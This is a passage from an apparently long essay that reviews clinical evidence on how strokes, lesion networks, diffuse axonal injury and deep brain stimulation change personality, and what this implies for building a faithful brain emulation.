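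The friends of an emulated person would find such changes even easier to explain. If the emulation talked constantly about God, or gave up accountancy for sculpture, they could reasonably suppose that waking up as a computer model would change anyone's outlook. They couldn't tell from its enthusiasm whether they were right. They might learn more from how it treated other people. The woman devoted to positivity, for example, showed little concern when someone she loved died.

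## Why can a tiny stroke change a person when a large one does not?

The frontal lesions in Manohar and colleagues' study averaged 17.5 cubic centimetres, but a stroke a tenth of that size deep in the brain can also change how someone behaves. Doctors traditionally call a small deep stroke lacunar if it is no more than about 15 millimetres across, a volume of less than two cubic centimetres. Many of these strokes weaken a limb or go unnoticed. A few leave a person disinhibited, or able to walk and talk but without any initiative.

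The evidence from strokes suggests that the builders of an emulation would have to know where its errors were, as well as keep the total amount of error small, because the size of an injury does not alone decide whether it changes a person.

### Small lesions deep in the brain

In 1984 Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had recovered from toxic brain damage. Their intelligence was normal and they had few or no problems with movement, but they did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the globus pallidus, a nucleus of at most a few cubic centimetres that relays much of the basal ganglia's output.

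A keen gardener with this condition might correctly explain how to prune a rose but sit at the window all day unless his wife handed him the secateurs. The same fault would be easy to miss in an emulation, because people would mostly judge it by asking it questions, and each question would prompt it to act.

In 1989, Laplane's group described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, some of whom had developed elaborate compulsive routines. In some patients, the damage seemed confined to the basal ganglia and neighbouring nuclei, yet the prefrontal cortex was underactive. A small lesion had apparently disturbed a much larger region that was itself intact.

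Damage to the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, changes behaviour more often than movement. In 1994 Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden pooled 240 published cases of basal ganglia damage. Among patients with caudate lesions, about 28% had lost initiative and about 11% were disinhibited. These figures probably overstate the risk because they come from published cases.

Strokes in the thalamus can have similar effects. In 1988 Julien Bogousslavsky and colleagues described a patient who became manic and behaved like someone with frontal damage after a stroke in the right thalamus. In 1992 Thomas Tatemichi and colleagues described six patients who had each had a small stroke in the genu of the internal capsule, a narrow passage for fibres between the thalamus and the frontal lobes. The patients became apathetic and inattentive. They also became forgetful, so they are poor examples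 of a change in character alone, but they show how much a small lesion can do where many fibres run close together.

### Lesions that seem to do nothing

The Rotterdam Scan Study scanned 1,077 people aged 60 to 90 and found that about one in five had had a stroke without knowing it. Most of these silent strokes were small and deep, like those that changed Tatemichi's patients so much.

"Silent" only means nobody had noticed a stroke. When the researchers followed about a thousand of the participants for several years, those with silent strokes were roughly twice as likely to develop dementia. Silent strokes in the thalamus were associated with a decline in memory, and those elsewhere with slower thinking. The researchers did not ask relatives whether anyone had become colder or less reliable, so some of the strokes may have changed people in ways that families attributed to age.

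At the other extreme, some people live with half a cerebrum. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere in a child whose epilepsy resists every other treatment. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had this operation as children. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual functional networks, with stronger connections between them than in healthy people. All six could hold a conversation and cooperate with hours of testing.

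These adults had lost hundreds of cubic centimetres of tissue, far more than any of the stroke patients. But epilepsy had often disabled the hemisphere before surgeons removed it, and a child's brain can reorganise as it grows. Nobody can say whether the operation changed their characters, because they had it before their adult characters had formed. Their cases show that a person can develop and function with much less brain tissue than usual. An adult who suddenly lost the same tissue would do far worse, and so, presumably, would an emulation of an adult with half of its model missing.

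### How often does a stroke change someone?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often strokes change personality as a whole, but the figures for apathy are better. Two reviews published in 2013 each pooled about twenty studies and found that roughly one stroke patient in three was apathetic. Most of those studies relied on rating scales that patients, carers or clinicians completed after the stroke, and some patients had probably never been very energetic. Apathy also overlaps with depression and fatigue.

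In *Investigations of Personality Trait in Subacute Post-Stroke Patients*, Lo Buono, Noto and colleagues (2022) studied personality more broadly, giving two questionnaires to 20 people one to three months after their first stroke. The patients reported anxiety, unstable emotions and rigid perfectionism. Those who reported more negative emotion also scored higher for avoidant, dependent and obsessive traits, with a correlation of 0.76.

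Lo Buono and colleagues took this correlation as a sign that the patients' personalities had changed, but it shows only that patients who scored high on one questionnaire tended to score high on the other. The researchers had no ratings from before the stroke and no comparison group, so the patients may have been anxious perfectionists all their lives. The patients also rated themselves, which is unreliable for anyone who cannot see that they have changed.

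In a 2004 study, Jon Stone and colleagues came closer to measuring change by asking carers to compare each patient's personality before and after the stroke. The carers said the survivors had become less patient, more easily frustrated and less confident. These changes are real to the family, but anyone who suddenly loses the use of an arm might become frustrated. To separate the effect of the lesion from the effect of disability, researchers would need to compare patients with equally severe disabilities but lesions in different places.

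### Hubs, bottlenecks and spare routes

In a hypothetical network of 11 brain regions, A1 to A5 form a group in which every region is linked to every other, and B1 to B5 form another such group. The eleventh region, T, is linked to A1, A2, B1 and B2 and provides the only route between the groups.

A1 has five links and T has four, so A1 is the more important hub judged by number of links alone. The table shows what happens when a lesion removes some of the regions. In the last two rows, the network also contains a spare region, U, with the same links as T.

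| Network | Regions removed | Remaining pairs with a route between them |
|---|---|---|
| Without U | A1 | 45 of 45 |
| Without U | A3, A4 and A5 | 28 of 28 |
| Without U | T | 20 of 45 |
| With U | T | 55 of 55 |
| With U | T and U | 20 of 45 |

Losing three regions from one group leaves all the surviving regions connected to one another, but losing T alone disconnects all 25 pairs that have one member in each group. Counting T's links would not reveal that it is a bottleneck, because it has few. Adding U makes the loss of T harmless, but only as long as U survives.

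Someone with one damaged globus pallidus can often rely on the other, which may explain why the patients Laplane described in 1984 had damage on both sides. A stroke usually affects one side, but a poison can kill vulnerable cells on both, as it did in these patients. A systematic error in an emulation, such as the wrong properties for one type of cell, would be more like the poison. It would affect both hemispheres, so neither side could compensate for the other.

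The table counts routes but leaves out the strength and direction of signals, as well as whatever work the lost regions did themselves. A lesion that removed A3, A4 and A5 would matter a lot if one of them was essential for feeling guilt. To identify the regions essential for empathy, Hillis (2013), in *Inability to empathize*, reviewed patients who had lost it after focal damage. Many regions become active when healthy people empathise with someone, but activity alone doesn't show which ones are necessary.

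Network researchers use the participation coefficient, which separates T from A1 better than a count of links does. A region's coefficient is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its links that go to each group. T sends half its links to each group, so its coefficient is 1 − (½² + ½²) = ½. A3 has all its links in one group, so its coefficient is 1 − 1² = 0.

In 2014 David Warren and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in patients. They studied 19 people with damage to six areas where several networks meet, and 11 with damage to two areas that simply have many connections. Damage where networks meet caused severe deficits across many kinds of thinking, while damage to the other areas caused narrower deficits.

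*Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* draws a similar distinction between hubs and specialised networks, but its examples of hubs include the default mode network, which is most active when people are not attending to the outside world. Warren and colleagues had argued that prominent regions of this network are hubs only in the weaker sense of having many connections. Which regions count as critical therefore depends on how "hub" is defined.

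Warren and colleagues followed behaviour as well as cognition, but their main result concerns how widely a patient's cognitive abilities were impaired, not how much their character changed. EVR, the accountant with the tumour, would have seemed mildly affected by that measure, because most of his abilities were intact. Damage to a major hub may be more likely to cause a general decline that everybody notices, whereas a narrower lesion could change someone's conduct and little else.

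*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) modeled a fly larva's brain and compared its real wiring with 1,000 shuffled versions that kept each neuron's number of connections and the set of connection strengths. Those properties largely determined the network's overall response, but how it routed particular inputs depended on the exact wiring. An emulation could therefore have a realistic overall level of activity and still send signals to the wrong places.

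### How lesion network mapping works

Lesions that cause the same symptom often lie in different places. Lesion network mapping tries to find out whether those places belong to one network. The method uses functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person rests in a scanner. Patients have rarely had such a scan before their injury, so researchers use scans of healthy people instead. A typical study has three steps:

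1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard map of the brain.
2. In scans of about 1,000 healthy people, they measure how strongly activity at the lesion's location correlates with activity everywhere else. This gives one connectivity map for each lesion.
3. They combine the maps and look for regions that nearly all the lesion locations have a connection to.

In 2018, Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to 17 published cases of people who had begun to break the law after a brain lesion. The lesions were in the medial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and various parts of both temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in all 17 cases. Yet all the lesion locations were functionally connected to the same network, which included regions involved in moral judgement and in valuing options. The connections differed from those of lesions that had caused four other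 syndromes. The result also held in 23 other cases where it was less certain that the lesion had come before the crimes.

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to aggression. The team searched thousands of abstracts and found 61 patients with a focal lesion, a published image of it, and new aggression, anger or irritability. The original reports did not describe the behaviour of 11 of these patients, whom the team included because they had committed violent crimes such as murder. Forty-seven of the 61 were male, and the average age was 33.

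The lesions were widely scattered. Twenty-three were in the frontal lobes and 22 in the temporal lobes. About 70% were in places functionally connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a less consistent pattern than several earlier studies had found for other symptoms. Miller and colleagues therefore used a computer to sort the lesions into groups with similar connectivity maps.

This produced two groups. The 14 lesions in the smaller group shared connections to the anterior cingulate, the front of the insula, the thalamus and parts of the basal ganglia. Their connectivity resembled that of lesions that cause akinetic mutism, a state in which an awake person hardly moves or speaks. The other 47 lesions had connections to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus, and 25 of the patients with these lesions had reportedly committed crimes.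 Miller and colleagues suggest that aggression reflects disturbed motivation in the first group and disinhibition in the second.

Both patterns held up in a comparison with 716 lesions that had caused 22 other syndromes. But 29 of the 61 patients had also been in Darby's study, so the new result is only partly independent of the old one. All the cases come from published reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often a lesion in either network makes someone aggressive.

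### One matrix, many maps

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method has a basic flaw. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, van den Heuvel had noticed the problem in December 2024, when a published network for psychosis looked to him much like those for addiction and depression.

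The flaw comes from the scans of healthy people. Their average connectivity forms a table, or matrix, C, in which each row lists one region's correlations with every other region. Mapping a lesion amounts to selecting the rows for the damaged regions, and combining the patients' maps means adding up those rows. If M records which regions each patient has damaged, the final map is the sum of the rows of M × C, which uses no other information about the patients.

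Suppose a brain has 20 regions, and one of them, H, has a correlation of 0.6 with every other region. All other pairs of regions have a correlation of 0.1, and every region has a correlation of 1 with itself. Five patients have lesions in five different regions, none of them H. Averaging each region's correlations with the five damaged regions gives 0.6 for H, (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.28 for each damaged region, and 0.1 for the rest. H would get the same top score from any five lesions outside it, whatever symptoms the patients had and even if they had none, so the score is not evidence that H is central to a symptom they share.

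Real correlations are less uniform, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found that the same thing happens in practice. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the map already correlates at more than 0.62 with the sum of all the rows in the matrix. They also took the lesions from a study of patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions, and repeatedly moved the lesions to random places. The new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how the team shuffled the lesions. Entirely artificial lesions produced similar maps.

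The team then re-examined 102 published networks and found a significant trace of this general pattern in 78. The insula, anterior cingulate and frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of the networks. Where the team had the lesion data, nine basic features of the healthy matrix explained, on average, 93% of the variation in the maps. Seventy of 78 maps failed even a lenient test of whether they differed from maps of random lesions.

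This makes the smaller aggression group hard to interpret. Its main regions, the anterior cingulate, insula and thalamus, are among those that van den Heuvel and colleagues repeatedly found for unrelated conditions. The sorting is also a problem, because Miller and colleagues grouped lesions by their connectivity and then tested whether each group's connectivity was unusual. Lesions sorted this way will tend to share a network whatever symptoms they cause, so the test is easier to pass than it looks.

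### What the method's users reply

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of the method's leading users, replied in February that the critique had left out an essential step. They say their own studies test each map against lesions that cause other symptoms, which should remove whatever all the maps have in common (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Darby's study and the aggression study both made such comparisons. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear guide to the procedure.

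Van den Heuvel does not think extra tests can fix a method that derives every network from one matrix. In simulations, he and his colleagues found that sets of lesions easily passed the usual tests if the lesions within a set overlapped even slightly. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), 64% of sets passed at 0.16 and nearly all did above 0.25. A network for crime could therefore pass simply because the lesions were concentrated in the frontal and temporal lobes. That concentration may well be real and important, but anyone can see it from the lesions without the network map.

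Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried a stricter test. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' size, shape and overlap, and kept only regions where the real map exceeded the random ones. This makes it harder for a region to pass just because it correlates with everything.

Networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed the strict test. The network for visual deficits centred on the visual cortex and the one for amnesia included the hippocampus, as neurologists would expect. No network passed for migraine, artificial lesions or a mixture of lesions from different conditions. The method can therefore find something real, at least for some symptoms, and the test can reject a map that looks convincing. Visual deficits are an easy case, though, because the regions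 where damage causes them are well known and close together.

Cui and colleagues had data on ten conditions, but not on crime or aggression. Until someone runs a similar test on lesions linked to crime and aggression, the two networks are plausible but unproven. Some newer studies already include random lesions as a routine check. For example, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 cases both with random lesions and with 97 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

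Even a network that passes would leave important questions open. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who thinks the truth lies between the two camps, points to a 2020 study in which the method could not predict patients' deficits from the location of their strokes. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, adds that correlations cannot show which pathway causes a symptom, or whether doctors should stimulate or suppress that pathway. So nobody can yet use these maps to list the connections that an emulation must get right to preserve someone's character.

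### Severed connections

The critique does not affect the original observations that the 17 people in Darby's study started to break the law after their lesions and that those lesions were in different places. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reject only the method, not the theory that symptoms can arise from disturbed networks.

Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2025 and studied damage to white matter. They examined 17 people with focal brain injuries and criminal behaviour and found disconnection in several tracts, according to Matschke (2026) in *Forensic neuropathology*. One was the right uncinate fasciculus, which joins the medial and orbital frontal cortex to the front of the temporal lobe and the amygdala. Others ran between the two frontal lobes, from the cortex to the basal ganglia, and along the cingulate.

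A cut in the uncinate fasciculus could explain why lesions in two different lobes have similar effects. If the amygdala responds to someone's fear but the signal never reaches the regions involved in weighing up options, that fear may have little effect on the person's decision. Damage to either end of the tract would then have much the same result. This finding depends on the anatomy of fibres rather than on correlated activity, so the objection about repeatedly sampling one matrix doesn't apply to it directly.

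Seventeen people is still a small sample, and they may be largely the same people Darby studied. Large frontal or temporal lesions also tend to destroy cortex and cut several tracts, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered. Kletenik and colleagues warn that a scan alone cannot establish why someone committed a crime. Matschke recalls Charles Whitman, who shot people from a tower in Texas in 1966 and left a note asking for an autopsy. The autopsy revealed a small tumour pressing on his amygdala, but most of the experts involved said nobody could establish a link between the tumour and the killings.

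The evidence lacks a comparison with people who have the same tract damage but have never hurt or robbed anyone. Researchers could look for them among ordinary stroke patients and ask relatives how the patients behaved before and after the stroke. The answers would begin to show how likely a severed connection is to change a person, which researchers cannot learn by studying only offenders, however carefully they map the lesions.

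## What happens when damage is scattered through the brain's wiring?

The lesions that Darby and Kletenik studied were focal, but a car crash can cause diffuse axonal injury, which damages axons throughout the white matter without destroying any large area. Of the common brain injuries, it is the most like an emulation with many small wiring errors. Many people's personalities change after a head injury, often for years. But scattered damage usually impairs their thinking too, so few of them resemble EVR, whose intelligence and memory stayed excellent.

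### From a turning head to a severed axon

When a car stops suddenly, a passenger's head can whip round while the brain lags behind the skull. *Current Opportunities for Clinical Monitoring of Axonal Pathology in Traumatic Brain Injury* explains that some parts of the brain also move more slowly than others, which stretches and shears the tissue.

The stretching rarely tears an axon, according to *Bleeding pattern in the early phase after experimental rotational acceleration*. More often it distorts the axon's internal skeleton, which the cell needs to transport proteins and other supplies. The supplies pile up at the damaged point and the axon swells. *The Dynamics of Neuroinflammation in Traumatic Brain Injury* cites autopsies that found this build-up in people who died only about half an hour after being injured.

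Over the next hours, some of the swellings narrow until the axon breaks. *Mechanisms of Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury AIS Grade Conversion*, a review of the same process in the spinal cord, reports that it starts three to six hours after the injury and peaks at 12 to 24 hours. The part of the axon beyond the break then degenerates, so its signals no longer reach the cells it connected to. Some axons degenerate much later.

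Scattered damage still affects some axons more than others. Sudden shear tends to injure axons where grey and white matter meet, according to *Diffuse axonal injury in brain trauma*, and in animal experiments axons without an insulating sheath were damaged more than those with one. An emulation might have a similar bias, because tracing software probably loses thin axons more often than thick ones. Errors concentrated in one kind of axon would be partly systematic, so they would not cancel out as random errors might.

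### Why a scan can look normal

An ordinary MRI scan can show bruises and bleeding but not single axons. *Diagnostic Problems in Diffuse Axonal Injury* calculates that each point in a typical scan covers about 30,000 neurons and estimates that such scans detect damage in only about half of patients with diffuse axonal injury. Doctors often look for microbleeds, tiny leaks from damaged blood vessels, but a vessel can break where the axons survive.

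Diffusion imaging measures how water moves through brain tissue. In white matter, water moves more easily along the axons than across them. Fractional anisotropy is a measure of how strongly the movement favours one direction, and it usually falls when axons are damaged.

*Detecting axonal injury in individual patients after traumatic brain injury* (Jolly, Bălăeţ and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a test for individuals. The researchers averaged fractional anisotropy over each of ten white matter regions in 92 people, at least six months after a moderate or severe head injury. They compared each patient with 103 healthy people. A patient's score for a region is z = (x − m) / s, where x is the patient's value and m and s are the healthy group's mean and standard deviation. A strongly negative score suggests injured axons. To avoid counting focal damage, the researchers left out any part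 of a region that overlapped a visible lesion.

Diffusion imaging found at least one abnormal region in 48 of the 92 patients, including five of the 16 whose ordinary scans looked normal. It found none in 16 of the 40 patients with microbleeds. One 43-year-old man had been unconscious for about two weeks after a road accident in childhood. He had recovered well and his ordinary scan showed no damage, but diffusion imaging found abnormalities in both hemispheres and in the corpus callosum, the broad band of axons between them. His memory and executive function were poor.

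Jolly and colleagues measured mood and sleep but not character. Their method averages over whole tracts, so a tract with some broken axons can still score as normal, and an abnormal score doesn't show how many are broken. Such scans therefore can't show how many severed axons it takes to change someone's personality, which is the figure an emulation's builders would most want.

### How many people change?

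*Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 101 studies of adults, 17 of which reported how common personality change was. Eight of the 17 counted patients diagnosed with secondary personality disorder, meaning that a medical condition had lastingly altered their personality. The other nine used broader definitions, and some relied only on relatives' reports that the patient had changed.

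| What the studies counted | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary personality disorder | 28.4% | 23.2–34.0% |
| Broad personality change | 68.1% | 53.4–81.2% |
| Broad change, without one outlying study | 73.7% | 65.4–81.3% |
| Broad change, adjusted for studies' risk of bias | 51.2% | 27.0–75.2% |
| Broad change, corrected for missing studies | 42.5% | 22.0–65.6% |

The review's abstract gives 29.1% for secondary personality disorder, which differs trivially from the figure in the table. That estimate barely changed when the team tested it in other ways, but the broad estimate depends heavily on the method. The last row adjusts for studies that found little change and may never have been published. Burns and colleagues conclude that, conservatively, between a third and a half of patients undergo personality change.

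Most of this change would not make an emulation untrustworthy. Burns and colleagues listed what the 101 studies had included under personality change. Irritability or frustration was the most common, appearing in 21 studies, followed by depression and mood swings in 17 each, apathy or emotional withdrawal in eight, loss of empathy in three and criminality in one. These are counts of studies, not patients, and researchers may not have asked about empathy. Still, the 68% is not the share of people who became cold or dishonest. Many of the people it includes may have become more short-tempered but kept the same values.

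Burns and colleagues also judge that the evidence linking personality change to particular lesions is poor. Case reports mention the frontal lobes most often, but doctors may be more likely to publish cases that fit their expectations. In one group study of 28 patients, scores for neuroticism and criminality rose regardless of where the damage was.

*Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury*, a Shanghai series of people injured in traffic accidents, suggests that location does matter. Personality disorder was about five times as common after frontal or temporal damage as after damage elsewhere. The rate differed less by severity, at 18.0% after mild injuries, 38.7% after moderate ones and 44.2% after severe ones. But the researchers did not analyse location and severity together, and severe injuries may damage the frontal and temporal lobes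 more often.

The people in this series were undergoing forensic assessment, so some had a reason to exaggerate. Two psychiatrists tried to exclude anyone who was feigning, but the researchers admit that the diagnosis still depends largely on medical history and behavior. The researchers also excluded people with earlier mental disorders, substance abuse or brain disease, which makes it less likely that the problems predated the accident. They did not count diffuse axonal injury separately. Some of the people without frontal or temporal damage may have had it, but the 11.0% rate in that group is not an estimate of how often scattered damage changes personality.

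### Does the change last?

Studies that followed patients for years mostly found that personality change persisted. Clinicians judged that 70% of 44 young adults with severe head injuries had changed after two years, and Burns and colleagues report almost the same rate after seven. In another group, 60% of 55 relatives saw a change after one year, and 74% of 42 saw one after five.

That rise need not mean that anyone got worse. The percentages correspond to about 33 relatives in the first year and 31 in the fifth, and the rate would rise if families who had seen no change were more likely to leave the study. In a third group, of 40 people with very severe injuries, the rate fell from 80% after two and a half years to 60% after 10 to 15 years, so some patients may recover slowly. One patient still had a changed personality 60 years after an injury from an iron bar, but was well integrated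 socially, with a great deal of family support.

Most of these groups were small and most of the injuries were severe, but the results suggest that living an ordinary life among people who remember the old personality often does not restore it. An emulation that could learn might not correct itself that way either.

### Does intelligence survive?

Diffuse axonal injury seldom occurs alone. Scheid, Walther and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive sequelae of diffuse axonal injury*, searched a databank of 299 people with head injuries and found only 18 whose scans showed microbleeds and no other abnormality. Most of the 18 had been deeply unconscious at first. When the team tested them, typically nine months after the injury, every one had some impairment. Memory and executive function were impaired most often, and half of the patients had moderate to severe memory problems. No area of thinking,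 including intelligence, was reliably spared. The number of microbleeds did not predict how badly a patient did on the tests.

*The pathophysiology of prospective memory failure after diffuse axonal injury* gives individual scores for another small group, all of whom had been in a coma. The 13 patients with a measured IQ averaged 78.5, with a range of 50 to 118 and two scores above 100. Without scores from before the injury, it is impossible to say how much each patient had lost, but the low average is hard to explain without some loss.

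Milder injuries may leave less lasting trouble. Wallesch and colleagues (2001), in *Outcome after mild-to-moderate blunt head injury*, tested 60 patients within about a month of the injury and again at 18 to 45 weeks. Those with signs of diffuse axonal injury improved markedly, while bruises in the frontal lobes led to more lasting problems with behaviour. *Neuropsychological sequelae of diffuse traumatic brain injury* (2005) compared 11 patients with diffuse injury and 11 with frontal bruises, with less encouraging results. Both groups behaved abnormally in the first month. Five to eight months after the injury, the diffuse group had considerable difficulty learning word lists and doing the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which EVR had done so well.

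Both studies used CT scans to identify diffuse damage. CT misses much of this damage, so some patients in the frontal groups probably had it too. Even so, diffuse damage seems to lower test scores more often than focal damage like EVR's does.

However, this pattern holds on average, and within a group the patients who think least well are not reliably the ones who have changed most. *A Biopsychosocial Framework for Apathy Following Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Quang, Wearne and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies in which between 31% and 72% of patients were apathetic, depending on the questionnaire and the cut-off. Patients with poorer cognition were slightly more apathetic, but the correlation was only −0.16, so cognition accounted for less than 3% of the variation in apathy. Imprecise questionnaires would weaken any correlation, so the true link may be stronger. But if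 an emulation had errors scattered through its wiring, a slight drop in its cognitive test scores would be a poor guide to whether it had also lost its drive.

### Damaged tracts and changed behaviour

A patient might seem apathetic only because he thinks too slowly to keep up. Studies of older people with small vessel disease best rule this out. In this disease, the brain's smallest blood vessels deteriorate and damage white matter in many places. *Differential relationships between apathy and depression with white matter microstructural changes* reports that apathetic patients had widespread white matter changes, even after the researchers adjusted for depression. Adjusting for the speed of patients' thinking gave much the same result. The affected tracts included the corpus callosum and the uncinate fasciculus, which Kletenik's group had found disconnected in people who committed crimes.

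*Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease is associated with deficits* found lower fractional anisotropy in several of the same tracts among the more apathetic of 67 patients. Apathy had no detectable relationship with the total amount of visible damage or the number of small strokes. The condition of particular tracts seems to matter more than the amount of damage, as it did for focal lesions. These are correlations, though, and apathy could also harm white matter by leading people to exercise less and neglect their blood pressure.

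There is less evidence from head injuries. Quang and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 40 patients in which informants reported more apathy in those with lower fractional anisotropy in the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a tract that joins the frontal lobe to regions further back. The overall grade of axonal injury did not predict apathy. *Abnormal neurite density and orientation dispersion in frontal lobe* linked an abnormality in the same tract on the left side to hyperactive and impulsive behaviour in young adults with head injuries.

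Dailey, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Elevated Aggression and Reduced White Matter Integrity in Mild Traumatic Brain Injury*, studied ten people six or 12 months after a mild brain injury. They described themselves as more aggressive than 16 healthy people did, although the two groups had similar average IQs (112 and 111). Across all 26 participants, those with signs of damage in the corpus callosum tended to be more aggressive (a correlation of 0.49 after allowing for age, sex and depression).

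This looks like EVR's separation of character from intelligence, but in people with much less obvious damage. The correlation may only reflect the difference between the two groups, though, since any two measures that differ between groups tend to correlate when researchers pool the groups. Seven of the ten had been injured playing sport, and aggressive players may be more likely to get hurt.

Berretta, Manni and Soligo (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior*, propose that broken tracts free the amygdala from frontal lobe control, so that a minor provocation produces rage. The idea is plausible, but Burns and colleagues consider the evidence for this kind of explanation poor. Dailey and colleagues detected no difference in the uncinate fasciculus, where we would most expect one if the theory were right, although ten patients are too few to rule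 out a difference.

### The injury or its consequences?

Suppose a bus driver comes home from hospital with constant headaches. He sleeps badly, has lost his licence and can no longer follow a conversation in a noisy pub, so he stops going. His wife says he has become bad-tempered and withdrawn. She is right, but perhaps none of this comes from damage to the parts of his brain that control temper or sociability. *Cognitive impairment in diffuse axonal injury patients with favorable outcome* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2023) notes that cognitive problems keep some patients out of social life even when doctors have rated their recovery as good. The people with brain injuries who advised Burns and colleagues emphasised fatigue and depression, which make it harder to socialise and tolerate stress.

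The best way to separate these causes is to compare people with brain injuries to people injured elsewhere in the body. *Risperidone versus placebo for aggression following traumatic brain injury* summarises two such studies. In one, 33.7% of 89 people with brain injuries were aggressive within six months, compared with 11.5% of 26 people with several injuries but none to the brain. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a third of the aggression in the brain-injured group would have occurred without any brain damage. That fraction is very rough, because only three people in the comparison group were aggressive. Aggression was also more common in patients who had drunk heavily, taken drugs or coped badly with other people before the injury.

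The other study compared people with brain injuries to people with spinal cord injuries, who also face disability and the loss of their old lives. Informants rated the 24 people with brain injuries as more verbally aggressive than the 21 with spinal injuries, so pain and grief don't seem to explain all of the bad temper after a brain injury.

Among 47 men followed for five years, anxiety and depression rose and then declined, but anger persisted, which also suggests that it was not just a sign of low mood. Fatigue does not seem to explain apathy either. Quang and colleagues found two studies on the question, and neither detected a link.

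Other people's behaviour may matter more than fatigue. In a Vietnamese study of 61 patients, those with more overprotective carers had more trouble planning and organising what they did. The carers may have taken over because the patients had stopped doing things for themselves, or the patients may have stopped because their carers were doing everything for them.

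## Can character shift when no tissue is lost?

Almost all the patients described so far had lost brain cells or the connections between them. An emulation could include every neuron and connection and still have a wrong setting, such as signals that are slightly too strong or the wrong level of serotonin (an example used by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). The closest clinical equivalents are people whose doctors have used an electrode or a drug to change how their brains signal.

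Doctors can turn a stimulator down or stop a drug, so researchers can compare the same brain in two states, which they can rarely do with a lesion. Most patients given these treatments don't have intact brains, because they have Parkinson's disease, which kills the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia. But those cells are missing both before and after a doctor changes the treatment, so their loss can't explain why someone's behaviour changes soon afterwards.

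### A few volts too many

In Parkinson's disease, the usual target for deep brain stimulation is the subthalamic nucleus, a cluster of cells below the thalamus that is smaller than a pea. The nucleus excites the part of the basal ganglia that holds back movement. The disease makes the nucleus overactive, and patients become slow and stiff. A surgeon passes a thin lead with several metal contacts into the nucleus, usually on both sides of the brain, and connects it to a device in the chest that sends about 130 pulses a second. The doctor then chooses which contact delivers the current and at what strength.

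Most of the nucleus deals with movement, but some parts connect to regions involved in thought and emotion. These parts lie within millimetres of the motor part, so current from a badly placed contact, or too much current from a well-placed one, can reach them.

Some patients then become manic. They are elated, restless and impulsive, talk fast and have an inflated opinion of themselves. *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* lists three proposed explanations: the voltage, the position of the active contact, and tiny injuries from the surgery. Doctors have ended the mania by lowering the voltage, switching to another contact, focusing the current more tightly or adding a mood stabiliser. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes a milder form of mania in two patients who had never had a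 mood disorder. Both moved much better after surgery and had no complaints, but their families reported harmful behaviour, which stopped when doctors readjusted the stimulation.

When a behaviour stops soon after a change in the stimulation setting, the setting very likely caused it. The effect does not always reverse, though. *Persistence of mania* describes a patient who remained manic after the stimulation stopped.

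*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after his operation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement and insight came back, but he could not leave his bed. They found no setting between these two states. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) reports that the gap between them had narrowed as his disease progressed.

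The doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulator was off. In that state he chose to have it on, which would leave him mobile but manic and no longer fit to make such decisions. As he wished, they had him committed to a psychiatric ward.

His case also suggests how an emulation's builders could go wrong without noticing. If they tuned a setting until the simulated body walked well, they might end up with the equivalent of the setting that made him manic.

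### Hasty choices

In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues showed one way stimulation might make people impulsive. They had patients with Parkinson's disease play a game in which they chose between paired symbols. The better symbol was correct 80% of the time in one pair, and 70% or 60% in the others. Once the patients had learned which symbols to prefer, the researchers mixed up the pairs. Some new choices were easy, such as 80% against 30%, but 80% against 70% was hard because both symbols had usually been correct.

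Healthy people slow down for hard choices, and so did the patients when their stimulators were off. With the stimulators on, the patients sped up. Dopamine medication did not have this effect, but it made patients worse at learning from choices that had turned out badly.

Frank's team had predicted both results with a computer model of the basal ganglia. When they removed the model's subthalamic nucleus, it selected an answer before properly comparing the options. This fault matched a change in real patients, although the model covered only one kind of choice.

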